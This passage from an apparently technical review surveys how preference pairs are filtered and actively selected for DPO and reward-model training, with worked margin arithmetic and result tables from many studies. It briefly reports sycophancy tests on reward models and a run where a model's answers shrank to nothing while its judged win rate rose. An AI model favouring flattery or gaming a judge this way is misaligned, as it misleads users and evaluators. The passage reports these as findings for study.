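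The experiments also lack a direct comparison with the 10% of pairs that have the largest gaps. The closest comparison is a version of Gao and colleagues' method that keeps only 10% of the data, and it mostly did no better than random selection. Their original method keeps at least half of the pairs, and they found that keeping far fewer hurts performance because only the simplest examples remain.

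The very hardest pairs seem to have lowered accuracy. When Qi and colleagues kept 5% of SHP instead of 10%, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 70.6% to 62.8%. Too little data probably didn't cause the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and about 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback were enough to reach 73.3%. This bottom 5% contains the pairs where the scoring model's scores most strongly contradict the labels, and many of those labels could be wrong because they come from Reddit votes.

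### The case for easier pairs

Gao and colleagues ranked pairs by validation loss and trained four models on the easiest 60% of Argilla-dpo-mix-7k or the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback. With either dataset, all four did better than when trained on all the pairs. Ordering the easy pairs by difficulty instead of shuffling them made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hardest pairs.

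They turned this into a method called Selective DPO, which they tested on UltraFeedback.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DPO, all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama 8B | DPO, all pairs | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama 8B | Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

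The 9% to 16% gain that they advertise is in percentage points of raw win rate. After correction for length, the gain is 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama, and they acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses. They also took the DPO scores from an earlier paper, so other differences in training may account for part of the gain.

Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with reinforcement learning. They trained a first reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by the size of its margin, and trained new reward models on the top part of the ranking. GPT-4 compared the resulting chat models' answers with the chosen responses in the test data. The best selection raised the win rate from 65% to 70% for a 3-billion-parameter model, from 80% to 90% for Llama 2, and from 64% to 75% for Mistral.

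These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Lin and colleagues tried several cut-offs and reported the best one for each model, but had only one result for training on the full data. The best random selections were chosen the same way, however, and reached only 62%, 80% and 69%. When the researchers reversed the ranking and trained on the pairs with the smallest margins first, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%.

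Deng and colleagues ran the most useful test of what "difficult" should mean, because they separated margins near zero from strongly negative ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs at a time. The table gives its win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47% | 84% | 83% |
| Highest reward-model margins | 66% | 82% | 91% |
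| Reward-model margins near zero | 42% | 77% | 73% |
| Most negative reward-model margins | 22% | 70% | 26% |
| Highest implicit margins | 31% | 92% | 90% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43% | 81% | 77% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 20% | 32% | 37% |
| Highest combined margins | 83% | 90% | 92% |
| Full dataset | 37% | 92% | 81% |

Training on pairs with margins near zero gave moderately worse results than training on random pairs, and training on pairs with strongly negative margins was often disastrous. Training loss fell as quickly on the negative pairs as on those with the highest margins, but it levelled off at a higher value on the pairs near zero. A negative margin therefore often marks a preference that a model can learn easily but that makes its answers worse according to the judge.

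Selecting the pairs with the highest margins sometimes gave worse results than selecting pairs at random. The results were much worse with implicit margins on the summaries and slightly worse with reward-model margins on HH-RLHF. Only the combined measure did well on all three datasets, which supports Deng and colleagues' argument for checking one source of margins against another.

### When wrong labels outweigh larger updates

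The argument from update size assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose a developer must choose between two groups of pairs. In the small-margin group, the model already scores the better response higher by 0.5, and 30% of the labels are wrong. In the large-margin group, the model scores it higher by 2, and 2% of the labels are wrong.

If m is the lead of the better response, a correct label pushes the lead up with weight 1 − σ(m). A wrong label pushes it down with weight σ(m), because the model disagrees with that label. With a share e of wrong labels, the average push towards the better response is

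(1 − e)(1 − σ(m)) − e σ(m) = 1 − e − σ(m)

| | Small-margin pairs | Large-margin pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the better response | 0.5 | 2 |
| Wrong labels | 30% | 2% |
| Push from a correct label | +0.38 | +0.12 |
| Push from a wrong label | −0.62 | −0.88 |
| Average size of a push, ignoring direction | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Average push towards the better response | +0.08 | +0.10 |

The small-margin pairs cause updates more than three times as large as those from the large-margin pairs, but they move the model less in the right direction because most of their updates cancel out. If every label were right, the small-margin pairs would be about three times as useful as the large-margin ones. They become less useful when more than about 28% of their labels are wrong.

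The cancelling pushes also add randomness. The standard deviation of a push is 0.46 in the small-margin group and 0.14 in the other group. The developer would need more than 17 times as many small-margin pairs to get an equally reliable average direction.

At the start of DPO, every pair has a weight of 0.5, so small-margin pairs don't have larger updates. The average push is then 0.5 − e, which is 0.20 for the small-margin group and 0.48 for the large-margin group.

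An error rate of 30% is plausible for some datasets. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times each and sorted the pairs by margin. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on fewer than half of the pairs in the lowest fifth and on 83% in the highest. Many of the disagreements probably involve near-ties or contested pairs, for which "wrong label" has no clear meaning, but labels chosen almost at random cancel out just as wrong ones do.

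The example assumes that every push towards a better response is equally valuable. In practice, the model may learn a new distinction from a small-margin pair, whereas a large-margin pair would repeat one it has already learned. If so, a developer could tolerate a higher error rate.

### Middle courses

Huang and colleagues combine two margins into a measure called alignment potential:

potential = |target margin| − |current margin|

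The target comes from a reward model and the current margin from the model in training. A pair with a target of 2 and a current margin of 0.2 has a potential of 1.8, so the model can still learn a lot from it. A pair with a target of 2 and a current margin of 1.9 has a potential of 0.1 because the model has already learned it. A near-tie with a target of 0.1 and a current margin of 0 also has a potential of 0.1. The measure therefore favours pairs that are easy for the reward model but still hard for the model in training.

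The absolute values cause a problem when the labels come from a source other than the reward model. If the reward model scores the rejected response 3 points higher, the target margin is −3 but counts as 3, so a probable labelling mistake can get a high score. If the current margin is −1 and the target is 2, the gap is 3, but the formula gives 1.

Pang and colleagues accept that small-margin pairs harm DPO, but attribute the harm to how DPO uses them. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall even when both become less probable. If the chosen response's log probability drops by 5 and the rejected one's by 15, the gap widens even though the model is less likely to write either. Pang and colleagues suggest that both probabilities fall more often when the two responses are similar.

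The MixDPO method first applies DPO to the pairs with larger rating differences, ordered from easy to hard. It then uses SFT on the chosen responses of the remaining pairs. In UltraFeedback, these are 7,387 pairs with a rating difference below 0.5. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, however, it scored lower than DPO, at 16.6% compared with 20.4%.

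Raising the cut-off to 1.5 sent about half of UltraFeedback to SFT and lowered the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 2.6%, below the model's 10.2% before any preference training. For a pair that sets honesty against kindness, SFT also discards the information that someone preferred one answer to the other.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure directly what each pair contributes. For each pair, they calculated how training on it would change the model's parameters, and compared the direction of that change with the direction of the average change from 3,000 held-out pairs. A pair has high influence if the two directions are similar. They then split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training two small models on each group.

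Low-influence pairs made the models worse on test pairs. High-influence pairs raised the average margin but eventually also raised the loss, probably because the models widened a few margins while narrowing many others. Only the middle group steadily improved both.

This calculation took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs on a 1-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two measures that take about five minutes: the implicit reward gap, and the difference in loss between the current model and one trained on held-out pairs. They keep the pairs in the middle range of both measures. They also tested Huang and colleagues' measure, so their paper gives the most direct comparison of the two approaches. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, averaged over four tests.

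| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 78% | 62% |
| Highest alignment potential | 80% | 68% |
| Middle range of both measures | 87% | 69% |

Both selections beat the full dataset, and on Qwen they were nearly equal. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama only on the pairs their method had dropped, the model's win rates were between 61% and 64% on the three tests they reported.

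### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure difficulty, since the same pair can be hard by one measure and easy by another. Qi and colleagues rank gaps from the most negative upwards, so their hard pairs may include many that are mislabelled. Lin and colleagues ignore the sign of the gap, so a pair counts as easy even when the reward model strongly favours the rejected response. Pang and colleagues use the ratings that produced the labels, so their margins are never negative.

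*Hard Examples Are All You Need* reports gains of up to 47% from the hardest examples and the smallest gains from easy ones, but this result has little bearing on which labelled pairs to keep. The paper measures the difficulty of prompts rather than of labelled pairs, by sampling several answers from the base model. It then trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rewards answers that score above the average for their prompt. The model learns nothing from a prompt it always answers correctly, because all its answers get the same score.

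Choosing the hardest pairs and choosing the easiest may also have more similar effects than the debate suggests. On UltraFeedback, Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 6,000 of the hardest pairs and got a raw win rate of 19.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Deng and colleagues trained a similar model on 6,000 of the easiest pairs and got 19.1%. Training on the full dataset gave 16.8% in the first study and 15.3% in the second. The two models had different starting points, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but much of the benefit in both studies could come from training on less redundant data.

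Label noise explains why cautious selection helps with a dataset such as HH-RLHF, but it can't be the only reason easier pairs work better. Wibisono and colleagues measured the quality gap in each pair with an oracle, a reward model assumed to give the true quality of every response. Easier pairs still gave better results in reward modelling, DPO and GRPO, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute. The advantage remained when they added noise to the reward estimates.

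A possible reason is that when two good answers differ only slightly in true quality, a model improves only slightly by learning to write the better one. This reasoning doesn't apply to hard tradeoffs such as the dementia pair, where two answers can be close in overall quality because large differences in opposite directions offset each other.

Model size also matters. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes on growing shares of Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, adding the easiest pairs first. Performance peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. Wibisono and colleagues likewise found that the advantage of easy pairs was greatest for smaller models. All these models are small by current standards, so the results may overstate how many pairs a leading laboratory should discard.

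Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that no pair is good or bad for every model. The pairs they selected overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families. Gao and colleagues, however, found that different models learn pairs in much the same order. Both can be right, because models may agree on which pairs are harder but differ in which range of difficulty is useful.

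Which selection works best can depend on the benchmark. Many of the hard pairs that Gao and colleagues dropped involve mathematics, which chat benchmarks hardly test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their Mistral model scored 40.7% after SFT, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Some of the loss came from correct answers in the wrong format, but keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Their other three models lost much less.

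Qi and colleagues' reward models show a similar weakness. Training on the selected Skywork pairs gave 61% accuracy in RewardBench's reasoning category, compared with 84% for the full dataset. Training on a random 10% gave 63%, so most of that loss came from using fewer pairs, not from choosing hard ones.

Even on the same benchmark, results can change with the judge. Pang and colleagues retested Selective DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On Llama 8B, its raw win rate was much higher than ordinary DPO's (30.4% against 16.8%), but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower (8.9% against 9.4%). Longer answers would explain that pattern. On an instruction-tuned version of Llama, Selective DPO's raw win rate was 1.1%, compared with 20.3% for DPO. Such a low score may reflect poor settings, and Pang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but it shows that the gains do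 not transfer automatically.

### What a win rate leaves out

A higher win rate doesn't show what happened to a model's values, because a judge may prefer an answer for being more accurate, more detailed or better organised. Few of the test prompts raise questions like the one about the dead wife, so a model could switch from advising the truth to advising a comforting story without any change in its win rate.

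Selecting pairs by margin could still cause such a switch. Suppose 1,000 pairs each set an honest answer against a kind one, and annotators chose the honest answer in 600 of them. A reward model that learns this pattern scores the honest answer higher by log(600 / 400), or 0.41. The 600 pairs then have a margin of 0.41 and the other 400 a margin of −0.41. If the developer drops every pair with a negative margin, as Deng and colleagues recommend, all the remaining labels favour honesty, although annotators chose it only 60% of the time. If the developer takes the pairs with the lowest margins first, the 400 that favour kindness are selected before any of the others.

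Lin and colleagues guarded against this kind of shift by keeping the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs constant as they filtered. With the best selection for Llama 2, the win rate rose from 74% to 86% on helpfulness prompts and from 86% to 93% on harmlessness prompts. But keeping those proportions fixed does not prevent the balance of opinion within each group from shifting.

They also tested their Llama 2 reward models for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that flatter or agree with the user, and for preferences related to personality and AI risk. The scores fluctuated considerably as the amount of training data changed, but the filtered data generally led to slightly less of the unwanted behaviour than random data. These tests are more relevant to values than a win rate is, but they only measure which answers a reward model scores higher, so they don't show what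 a chatbot trained with it would tell someone who asked for advice.

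## Choosing which pairs to have labelled

Filtering works on pairs that have already been labelled. A developer who is still collecting data can instead choose which pairs to send to annotators, a practice called active selection. The aim is to get an equally good model from fewer labels. Developers have to choose pairs before anyone has judged them, so they need a rule that predicts how useful each label will be. Researchers disagree about whether close pairs are the useful ones.

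### The loop

Most methods repeat one cycle, which Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, ran as follows. (This is not the team that filtered HH-RLHF by margin.)

1. The current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which makes 3,000 candidate pairs.
2. A rule scores every pair.
3. The developer buys labels for 50 pairs with high scores.
4. DPO trains the model on the new labels.
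5. The updated model writes new responses, and the cycle starts again.

Each round needs new responses because the old ones resemble the model's current answers less and less. People would have to label the new responses while the experiment was running, so most researchers use a reward model or an AI judge instead. Their experiments therefore show how quickly a model learns one scorer's preferences, and they contain no real disagreement between people.

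### How much one label can reveal

Suppose response A leads response B by a margin m, so that A wins with probability p = σ(m). The slope of a label's log probability with respect to m is 1 − p if A wins and −p if B wins. Statisticians define the information in a label as the average square of this slope:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information one label gives about a pair's margin is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the labeller prefers the first response. This is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.05 at a margin of 3, so one label on an evenly matched pair gives as much information about its margin as five or six labels on a pair with a margin of 3. With 100 independent labels, the standard error of the estimated margin is 0.20 for the evenly matched pair and 0.47 for the other. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a lopsided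 pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which gives little information about how good either player is.

But a developer wants to learn something that applies to other pairs too. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the information about the weights also depends on how much the two responses differ in those features. With a single feature, this information is p(1 − p)x², where x is the difference. For example, if the feature is the number of correct facts in an answer and each one adds 1 to the reward, the margin equals x.

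| Margin | Information about this pair's margin | Information about the value of a fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Comparing two answers with the same number of facts can't show how much a fact adds to the reward, and the most useful difference in reward is about 2.4. Under the theory, pairs in which either response is equally likely to be preferred are therefore the best choice only among pairs whose responses differ equally in their features. So Shen, Sun and Ton recommend varied pairs with moderate differences in reward.

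Researchers tested eight selection rules on HH-RLHF prompts, with a reward model as the annotator. The best rules chose pairs that together gave the most information about all the weights, and they beat rules that chose the closest pairs or the largest margins. They worked even better when the researchers collected labels in small batches and retrained often. These rules treat the reward model as linear in its last layer, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks.

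### The pull towards near-ties

A rule that uses only p can waste money on near-ties. If 1,000 people label the kitten names and split 500 to 500, p(1 − p) is still 0.25, so the rule would keep selecting that pair for more labels. The pair about the father with dementia would get the same score. The rule also has to use the model's own estimate of p, so it skips pairs where the model is confident but wrong, even though a label would correct the mistake.

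Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that the extra labels should go to near-ties, because their winners are hardest to determine. They score each pair by the uncertainty of its estimated margin minus the size of that margin. Suppose one pair has an estimated margin of 2 ± 1.5 and another has 0.2 ± 0.6. The scores are −0.5 and 0.4, so the rule picks the second pair. A rule based on uncertainty alone would pick the first, although its winner is already clear.

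They prove that this can save many labels. If 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a margin of 1 and the other has a margin of 0.1, the widest-range rule needs about 100 / 0.1², or 10,000, labels to find every winner, leaving out constants and logarithms. Their rule needs about 100 + 1 / 0.1², or 200.

By the same formula, near-ties take many labels to settle. If the last margin were 0.01, their rule would need about 10,000 labels, nearly all of them used to find out which of two kitten names is very slightly more popular. Using labels this way makes sense only if finding the winner is equally important for every pair.

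On HH-RLHF, Zhao and Jun's rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out labels than random choice and four other rules, averaged over 50 runs. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated margins did worse at first but eventually came close to matching it. The experiment trained only a final scoring layer on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model, and Zhao and Jun leave open how a better reward model would affect the chatbot trained with it.

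### Ensembles and gradient coverage

An ensemble can separate a pair that is known to be close from one that the models haven't learned yet. A common measure is

disagreement = H(average p) − average H(p)

Here H is entropy in bits, and each model in the ensemble has its own p. If every model gives the kitten names a probability of 0.5, the disagreement is 1 − 1, or 0. If half the models give a pair 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the average is again 0.5, but the disagreement is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53. Labels on near-ties should gradually bring the models into agreement, after which the rule stops selecting those pairs.

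The rule also stops requesting labels for the dementia pair once the models all predict that people split evenly. This is as intended, since more labels wouldn't change the reward model, but it gives no priority to questions on which people firmly disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026) suggests that most earlier work on uncertainty estimates would have benefited from starting with models already tuned for reward modelling.

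*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) instead sends pairs the reward model is uncertain about to a stronger AI judge during reinforcement learning. This is quick, but Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge doesn't reliably identify the pairs people disagree on.

Gradient coverage looks for pairs that would teach the model something different from the pairs it has already seen. For each candidate, ActiveDPO computes g, the direction in which the model's parameters would move to widen the gap between the two responses. A matrix V records the directions of the pairs already labelled, and the score is

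√( gᵀ V⁻¹ g )

Suppose there are only two directions, and V has a coverage of 10 in one and 1 in the other. A new pair in the well-covered direction scores 1/√10, or 0.32, and one in the other direction scores 1. After a few pairs of kitten names, another similar pair would score low even if it were perfectly tied. But the formula doesn't contain p, so a trivial pair of an unfamiliar kind can score as high as a difficult one.

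ActiveDPO generally led to higher rewards than choosing pairs at random or by two other rules, in tests on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In one setting, the methods ended with about the same reward. The reward model that supplied the labels also graded the results, on 100 prompts per task, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice the improvement.

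Lin and colleagues also trained two versions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on different example responses, then gave both the same three sets of preference pairs. The set that worked best for one version worked worst for the other. If that holds more widely, pairs chosen for one model may be of little use for another.

### Large gaps instead of uncertainty

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for choosing pairs, using the UltraFeedback prompts. Thirty models answered each prompt, a rule picked two of the answers, and an AI judge labelled them. An ensemble predicted each answer's reward and how uncertain that prediction was. The researchers then used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter chat model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives each model's gain over its starting point, on a scale from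 0 to 1.

| Rule | Pair it chooses | Chat model, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | Two answers that may each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | A probable best and a probable worst answer | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest gap that is still plausible | +0.120 | +0.339 |
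| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small Qwen model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse chat model than choosing pairs at random. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the difference of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as meaningful. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two rules that favored pairs with a large gap between the responses, produced good chat models and good reward models. Chat models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

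Melikidze and colleagues explain that clear pairs give a less noisy signal, and that rules such as DTS often pair two strong answers that differ little. This agrees with much of the evidence for keeping easier pairs when filtering. DeltaQwen, which assumes that the larger model's answer is better and uses no preference labels, had the highest chat score. Much of what DPO learned from these data was evidently the difference between strong and weak answers, which a developer can get without preference labels.

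The advantage of large gaps depends partly on the training method. Random pairs worked much better with two alternatives to DPO than with DPO itself, but only when there were many pairs. The candidate answers also came from models of very different ability, which made very large gaps easy to find. A developer who samples every answer from one model will find fewer such gaps.

Selecting pairs with large rating gaps would also tend to leave out hard tradeoffs. The AI judge averaged its ratings for honesty, helpfulness and two other qualities, so if one answer was more honest and the other more helpful, those differences could cancel out and leave a small gap.

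### Whether selection beats chance

Random choice is a strong baseline because it takes almost no work and automatically covers many kinds of prompt. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with active selection on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models wrote new responses throughout training. Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 each served as annotator in turn and then compared the trained models with their SFT versions.

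Active selection did not consistently beat random choice on win rate. By the published averages, random choice did better in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, scorer and dataset. When GPT-5 labelled UltraFeedback pairs for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate was 54.7% with random choice and 49.0% with active selection, which was no better than the SFT model. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it.

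The rule in this experiment first selected prompts for which the model's own responses had high entropy, meaning that the model gave them low probabilities on average. Among those prompts, it then selected the pairs with the *largest* implicit margins. The results therefore count against this way of combining uncertain prompts with clear pairs, but the experiment did not test selecting near-ties.

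The rule comes from earlier work by Muldrew and colleagues, which other researchers have interpreted in opposite ways. *CoAct* (2026) describes the method as choosing the pairs whose order the model is least certain about. Lin and colleagues, like Oh and colleagues, read it as favouring large margins. Lin and colleagues suggest that its benefits fade because some large margins early in training are confident mistakes that labels can correct, while later most are right and the labels only confirm what the model has learned.

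Active selection did seem to protect one fragile model. Oh and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for harmlessness, with Beaver, a reward model for helpful answers, as the annotator. The model's average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random selection and stayed level with active selection. The results with random selection varied enormously between three runs, which suggests that the average reflects an occasional collapse. In one such collapse, the model's responses shrank from about 206 characters to nothing, yet its win rate rose above 70%.

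This protection did not hold in every setting. On UltraFeedback, with the Skywork reward model as annotator, the same Gemma model lost more than 9 points with either method. In another setting, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 9.4 points with active selection but gained 1.1 with random choice. With only three runs per setting, a single collapsed run can determine which method looks safer.

### Buying a label for one goal at a time

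A label for helpfulness may teach a model something even when a harmlessness label on the same pair would not. Vu and colleagues built their method, OGC-DPO, around this difference. Each query consists of a pair and one goal, and its score is

|q − p_k| × novelty

Here q is the model's current probability of preferring response A, and p_k is the predicted probability that goal k favours A. Each goal has a small add-on model that predicts p_k from the labels collected so far. Novelty is measured by gradient coverage, as in ActiveDPO, but with a separate record for each goal. The table shows the first factor for four earlier pairs, using invented probabilities.

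| Pair | Model prefers A (q) | Helpfulness favours A | Harmlessness favours A | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of 80: 12 (A) or 95 (B) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Kitten: Smoky (A) or Pebble (B) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Poisonous gas: quantities (A) or refusal (B) | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Dementia: truth (A) or comforting story (B) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The kitten names score zero because the model already matches both predictions, even though the outcome of a label is as uncertain as it could be. OGC-DPO therefore avoids near-ties that uncertainty rules would select. On the gas pair, the two predictions are 0.85 apart, so at least one gap must be 0.425 or more, whatever the model prefers. This is why the method tends to select conflicts.

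The dementia pair scores low because neither goal covers the choice in it. Separate labels for honesty and kindness could give it a high score. The method can find conflicts only between goals the developer has thought to list.

Vu and colleagues ran six rounds with 300 labels each, spending the first round on random queries. They used reward models as annotators and had GPT-4o compare the final answers with those of the starting model. Results on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts were:

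| Model | Win rate, random choice | Win rate, OGC-DPO | Reward on the weaker goal, random choice | Reward on the weaker goal, OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.9% | 70.0% | 5.43 | 6.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.5% | 76.4% | 3.79 | 7.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.7% | 59.3% | 8.54 | 9.13 |

The gains were much smaller on UltraFeedback, which has four goals, and HelpSteer, which has five. Average reward there was 0.09 to 0.65 points higher than with random choice, which scored between 67 and 80. OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but the highest win rate in only six. The published error ranges cover repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so they don't show how many of the small gains would recur if the models were trained again.

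In the same experiment, ActiveDPO reached a win rate of only 41.1% with Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, far below random choice. This may be partly because ActiveDPO had to use its label budget on both goals for every pair it chose, so it covered fewer pairs. Still, the result shows that an advantage over random choice on summaries may not carry over to safety questions.

### What the conflicting pairs contributed

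To test whether conflicts helped, Vu and colleagues reran OGC-DPO without them, filling the budget with pairs on which the goals agreed. Average reward fell in all nine settings. The drop was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF for Qwen and Llama, and small on the other two datasets.

Li and colleagues found that models did worse as the share of conflicting pairs rose, but they trained on fixed sets of pairs. OGC-DPO instead chooses which goal to ask about, and combines the goals during training with a method designed for conflicting updates. Conflicts may therefore be harmful when a developer trains on all of them and useful when a rule selects them for what they add. However, the test without conflicts only compares keeping all the conflicts with removing them all, and includes no version that keeps only the useful ones.

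Vu and colleagues use examples to distinguish informative conflicts from uninformative ones. They call a conflict informative if it poses a real tradeoff between goals, as when one response gives a senator's home address and the other declines, or if it shows the model a better way to refuse. A conflict is uninformative if both responses are of the same kind. In one such pair, a user asks how to use emotional manipulation to gain people's trust, and both responses are bare refusals. One scores 1.98 higher on helpfulness and the other 2.62 higher on harmlessness, apparently because of small differences in wording.

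OGC-DPO's score would not reliably distinguish these pairs. If its predictions matched those of the reward models, the two refusals would have probabilities of about 0.88 for helpfulness and 0.07 for harmlessness, so the gap on one goal would be at least 0.40. For the address pair, it would be at least 0.50, which is only slightly more. The novelty factor may not help, because the method rescales every gradient to the same length, so a tiny difference in wording can count as much as a difference in substance.

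Finding out whether people disagree about a tradeoff takes several labels per pair. With 1,000 labels, a developer could cover 1,000 pairs once or 100 pairs ten times, but a developer who selects pairs to improve a single reward model has little reason to choose the second plan. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method that selects conversations and annotators together, to learn as much as possible about the reward model. For the dementia pair, a developer would instead need annotators who differ in how they weigh honesty against kindness.

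## Writing pairs that pose a real choice

Selection rules can only pick from responses that models have already written, so they can't help if no model offered a grieving user religious comfort. Pooling public datasets doesn't fill every gap either. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a search of public data for pairs in which one response clearly follows a given value better than the other. The search yielded 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values, but the researchers dropped the other values on their list because too few pairs involved them.

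Developers who want the missing pairs have to create them. They can vary the responses to ordinary prompts, or start with prompts in which two values conflict.

### What people choose and what models write

Before they built Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta measured the gap by surveying 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The 60 prompts covered everyday uses, such as getting productivity tips or choosing electronics for a five-year-old niece. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose among four short responses to each.

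Most sets of responses varied along one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy, diversity and protecting the environment. In these sets, two responses were at opposite ends of a scale, a third was balanced, and the fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's default answer, written without instructions about values.

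The researchers scored each choice from 0 (traditional or survival) to 1 (secular-rational or self-expression) and averaged each person's scores. The averages clustered around the middle but varied widely within every country. Then 21 models answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quarter of the chart. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both scales.

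This 41% leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, so it doesn't measure how many people are happy with what models write. People chose the default 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The researchers left these choices out because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave people two ways to pick that end of a scale. That is a fair reason, but many people evidently liked the default answer.

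The lack of variety matters most when annotators compare responses, since they rarely see more than four at a time. On average, only 15% of sets of four independently sampled English responses included a traditional one, and 30% included a survival one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues write that such answers were missing in 60% to 80% of cases, although their averages imply 85% and 70%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not reliably help.

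### Asking one model for different values

Sampling more responses would be an expensive solution. If each response has the same chance q of expressing traditional values, a set of four contains at least one such response with probability

1 − (1 − q)⁴

A probability of 15% implies a q of about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 independent responses for a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional response, and more if some prompts almost never produce one.

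In negatively correlated sampling, one model writes four responses together, so including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction asks for "four responses that represent diverse values" and doesn't name any values. With this method, average coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values.

One of the prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent answers all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one praised slowing down to enjoy a conversation, while another suggested spending five minutes on the task.

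To test whether this variety helps training, Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared three sources of responses to PRISM's prompts: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o picked the response that best expressed a chosen value. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT and DPO, and the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference.

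| Value to learn | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The researchers also tried SFT alone, SFT followed by GRPO, and placing ten examples in the prompt. When they steered the same 8-billion-parameter model towards traditional values, using negatively correlated responses instead of PRISM's original ones raised the win rate from 56% to 70% for SFT and from 58% to 83% for GRPO. Negatively correlated responses gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of four methods, four values and two model sizes. The exception was using examples in the prompt to steer the smaller model towards survival values.

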